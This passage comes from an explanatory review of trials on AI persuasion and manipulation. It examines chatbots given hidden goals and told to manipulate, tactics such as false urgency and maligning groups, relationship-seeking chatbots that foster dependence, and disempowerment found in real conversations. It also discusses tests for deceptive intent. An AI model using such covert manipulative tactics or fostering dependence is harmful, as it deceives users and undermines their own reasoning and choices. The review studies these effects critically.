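- a conversation with the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs moved, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios. A belief counts as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. It counts as "reversed" if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint.

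| Belief change | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can make differences look larger than they are. Their highest odds ratio, 4.76, corresponds to the rise from 17% to 49% in the finance task.

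Participants also had chances to act on their views. In the finance task, 62% of those who talked to the model with manipulative instructions staked a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who saw flip cards. In the policy task, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%. The groups did not clearly differ on the other four measures of behaviour, such as donating money or paying for a trial of a supplement.

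The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions changed participants' beliefs about equally often. The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict how well it changes minds.

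This conclusion rests mainly on the policy task, the only one in which the researchers counted tactics. In the health task, instructions to manipulate raised the share of reversed beliefs from 41% to 55%. The counts are also uncertain because the model that judged the replies was right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% on a harder set.

Participants were more likely to adopt the model's view when it maligned other groups or raised doubts about the people and institutions around them, and less likely when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are associations, and the tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both why the model used the tactic and why it seemed to fail. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers would have to assign it at random.

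Participants in India differed from those in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers infer that results from one country may not apply in another. However, these comparisons combined all three conditions, including the flip cards. Participants in India were more willing to give up money for a supplement, for example, but that might have been true whatever they had seen. To find out whether the model affected them more, we would need to compare the difference between the model and flip-card results across countries.

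### Warning users about manipulation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used the same manipulative agent for everyone and varied what users knew about it. They had 488 people in the US seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels identifying its tactics and possible hidden motives.

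Participants' beliefs moved towards the agent's goal by 15.3 points out of 100 without warnings and by 3.3 points with them. The difference of 12 points is the average effect of the warnings.

Every participant talked to the agent, so the 15.3 points aren't its average effect. Participants chose from topics on which they had given some of their lowest ratings for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If 3 of the 15.3 points came from that tendency, the agent's effect would be 12.3 points, and the warnings would have removed almost all of it rather than the 78% the researchers report.

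The trial had no honest chatbot, so we can't tell how much such warnings would also discourage people from following good advice. The tactic labels came from the agent's own plans, which a real warning system wouldn't have. Smith and colleagues used a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its labels hardly agreed with those of human annotators.

### A month of daily conversations

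In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text (the default), a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic (the default). They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

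Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Since every participant used a chatbot, we can't tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day, the engaging voice appeared to reduce emotional dependence by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with text. But daily use was itself an outcome, averaging 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for it leaves out any effect the voice has by keeping people talking, which is the same mistake as treating trust as context in the earlier example.

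This could change the sign of the result. In the same analysis, each extra minute of daily use was associated with about 0.10 more dependence. If that relationship were causal, the extra 1.8 minutes would add 0.18, and the total effect of the engaging voice would be an increase of 0.07. It may not be causal, because dependent users may choose to talk for longer. Comparing the randomised groups without adjusting for time would avoid this problem. The comparison should also not adjust for the "initial" level of dependence, because the researchers measured it after the first week, when the voice could already have affected it.

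In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They added a "steering vector" to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make its replies warmer and more personal, or subtracted it to make them colder and more formal, and they could choose the size of the change. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional or political topics.

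Compared with the versions that avoided relationships, the versions that sought them had these average effects, on scales from 0 to 100:

- feeling understood by the chatbot rose by 10.3 points;
- sadness when conversations ended rose by 6.0 points;
- the desire for AI companionship in future rose by 5.8 points;
- seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool rose by 14.5 points.

One trial of conversational AI found no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Participants initially found relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Moderate relationship-seeking tended to produce more attachment than the strongest level.

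Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. They call this figure the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology.

This net figure corresponds to about 25% of users showing the pattern with the relationship-seeking versions and 21% with the others. By the bounds described earlier, the relationship-seeking versions caused the pattern in between 4% and 25% of users.

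### How the control condition changes the effect

The table sets out the five trials in the terms of the causal model.

| Trial | Action | Context | Outcome | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | persuasive conversation | issue, first opinion | later opinion | no persuasive conversation, or a written message |
| Akbulut and colleagues | conversation with a model that has a hidden goal | country, task, first belief | later belief, commitments | one-sided flip cards |
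| Smith and colleagues | warnings about a manipulative agent | topic, first belief | later belief | same agent, no warnings |
| Fang and colleagues | type of voice, assigned topic | earlier loneliness and socialising | loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | text, free choice of topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | relationship-seeking chatbot | earlier health and interest in AI companionship | attachment, health, interest in AI companionship | relationship-avoiding chatbot |

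All of these designs can estimate average effects, but they compare the AI with different alternatives. Only Hackenburg and colleagues compare people who talked to a persuasive model with people whom no one tried to persuade. Neither of the month-long trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so neither can show whether regular use makes people lonelier or more attached to AI than they would have been without it.

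Akbulut and colleagues' results show how much a model's measured effect depends on the default it is compared with. With manipulative instructions, the model strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in the health task and 49% in the finance task. The flip cards used as the default strengthened 58% of beliefs in health and 17% in finance, so the measured effect was only 1 percentage point in health but 32 in finance. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been more convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. The small effect in health therefore doesn't show that the model can't change people's minds about health.

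In Kirk and colleagues' trial, whether emotional conversations look harmful depends on what they are compared with. Participants who discussed emotional topics for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who discussed politics did better than that group, by 0.09 standard deviations. People who had emotional conversations may therefore have missed a benefit they could have got from talking about something else. The comparisons with the one-conversation group are less reliable, because the researchers didn't randomly decide who would have one conversation and who would have a month of them.

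The relationship-avoiding default versions were colder than the unmodified model, so the 6-point rise in sadness isn't the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer. A company considering that change would need to compare the warmer version with its current one.

### Real conversations with no comparison group

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. By their definition, a conversation disempowers a user to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. They used an automated tool to rate each conversation's potential to do this. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which they found in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people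 discussed relationships or their way of life.

Records like these show what the assistant did and some of the context, but rarely the outcomes, which is why Sharma and colleagues measured potential. The study also has no comparison group, although the definition concerns a change in the user and so needs a default to compare against. Some users repeatedly asked Claude to write their messages to romantic partners. Without Claude, one of them might have written something more sincere, copied a message from a website or sent nothing.

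The evidence of actual disempowerment comes from what users said afterwards. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second comment is a counterfactual claim about one person, which a trial can't usually provide. The user who made it knows more about her own intentions than any researcher does. But she never saw what would have happened if she had followed her intuition, and regret may lead her to overestimate how well it would have gone. We also can't use such comments to estimate how common the problem is, because they come only from users who returned to tell Claude about it.

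In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. A trial that randomly assigned users to the old or new model could separate the model's effect from these changes.

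### When is an effect manipulation?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four considerations that definitions of manipulation draw on: the system's incentives, its intent, whether its influence is covert, and whether that influence is harmful. The size of the effect measured in a persuasion trial doesn't settle any of them. For example, a chatbot that corrected a false belief with good evidence would do well in such a trial, but few people would call it manipulative.

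The persuasion trials reveal little about incentives, because the researchers told the models which position to promote. The results show what models can do when instructed, which may differ from what training would lead them to do unprompted. Users' ratings are more informative about incentives. Among Kirk and colleagues' participants, preference for the relationship-seeking versions was strongest at the start, and Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Training on immediate approval could reward both kinds of behaviour. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may not act on an incentive, or may learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing.

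Intent requires a system to choose its behaviour because of what the behaviour will bring about. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a causal test in which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is sufficient reason for it to choose its policy over an alternative. Roughly, the agent would be willing to switch to the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

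The paper's example is a game in which a defender is either strong or, less often, weak. The attacker can't see which, and attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is to stand its ground even when weak. The honest policy would be to stand its ground when strong and retreat when weak, and the defender would choose it if the attacker were certain not to attack. The defender therefore bluffs to prevent an attack.

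This test helps define deception, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as deliberately causing false beliefs. To establish that a chatbot deceived someone, we would have to show that it caused her to hold a belief, that the belief was false, and that the chatbot acted in order to cause that belief. A chatbot that repeats an error from its training data may meet the first two conditions but not the third.

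The trials provide some evidence for the first two. They show that chatbots change beliefs on average, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that many of the models' claims were inaccurate, although they didn't measure whether participants believed them. None of the trials tested intent by guaranteeing the outcome. Researchers could do this by telling a model that the user had already made an irreversible decision in its favour. If the model then stopped using manipulative tactics, that would suggest it had been using them to persuade the user. The test depends only on behaviour, so researchers wouldn't need to know how the model works internally.

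Influence is covert to the extent that people don't realise how a system is trying to change them. Asking participants directly whether they noticed is unreliable, because the question may prompt them to say they did. Akbulut and colleagues instead asked participants in the policy task whether the chatbot had given a balanced and objective perspective. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 when the model had only a hidden goal, and 3.5 when it also had instructions to manipulate, although both versions argued for one side. In Smith and colleagues' trial, beliefs moved much less when the interface exposed the tactics, which suggests that covertness matters. But the interface also explained how the tactics might work and what harm they might do, so greater awareness may not account for the whole difference.

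Carroll and colleagues treat harm as a separate question because some manipulation may be beneficial. One possible case is making organ donation the default, which raises registrations partly because people don't bother to change it. Akbulut and colleagues argue instead that manipulation always does some harm, even if it leads to a good result, because it undermines a person's ability to reason. The measure of counterfactual harm can accommodate either view, because the utility function can count being manipulated as bad for the user or leave this out.

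None of the trials estimated counterfactual harm. Doing so is difficult for the reasons described earlier, and also because it would be unethical to knowingly expose people to serious losses. In the finance task, for example, the funds were fictional, so there is no fact about whether a participant would have been better off if the model hadn't persuaded her to choose the riskier one.
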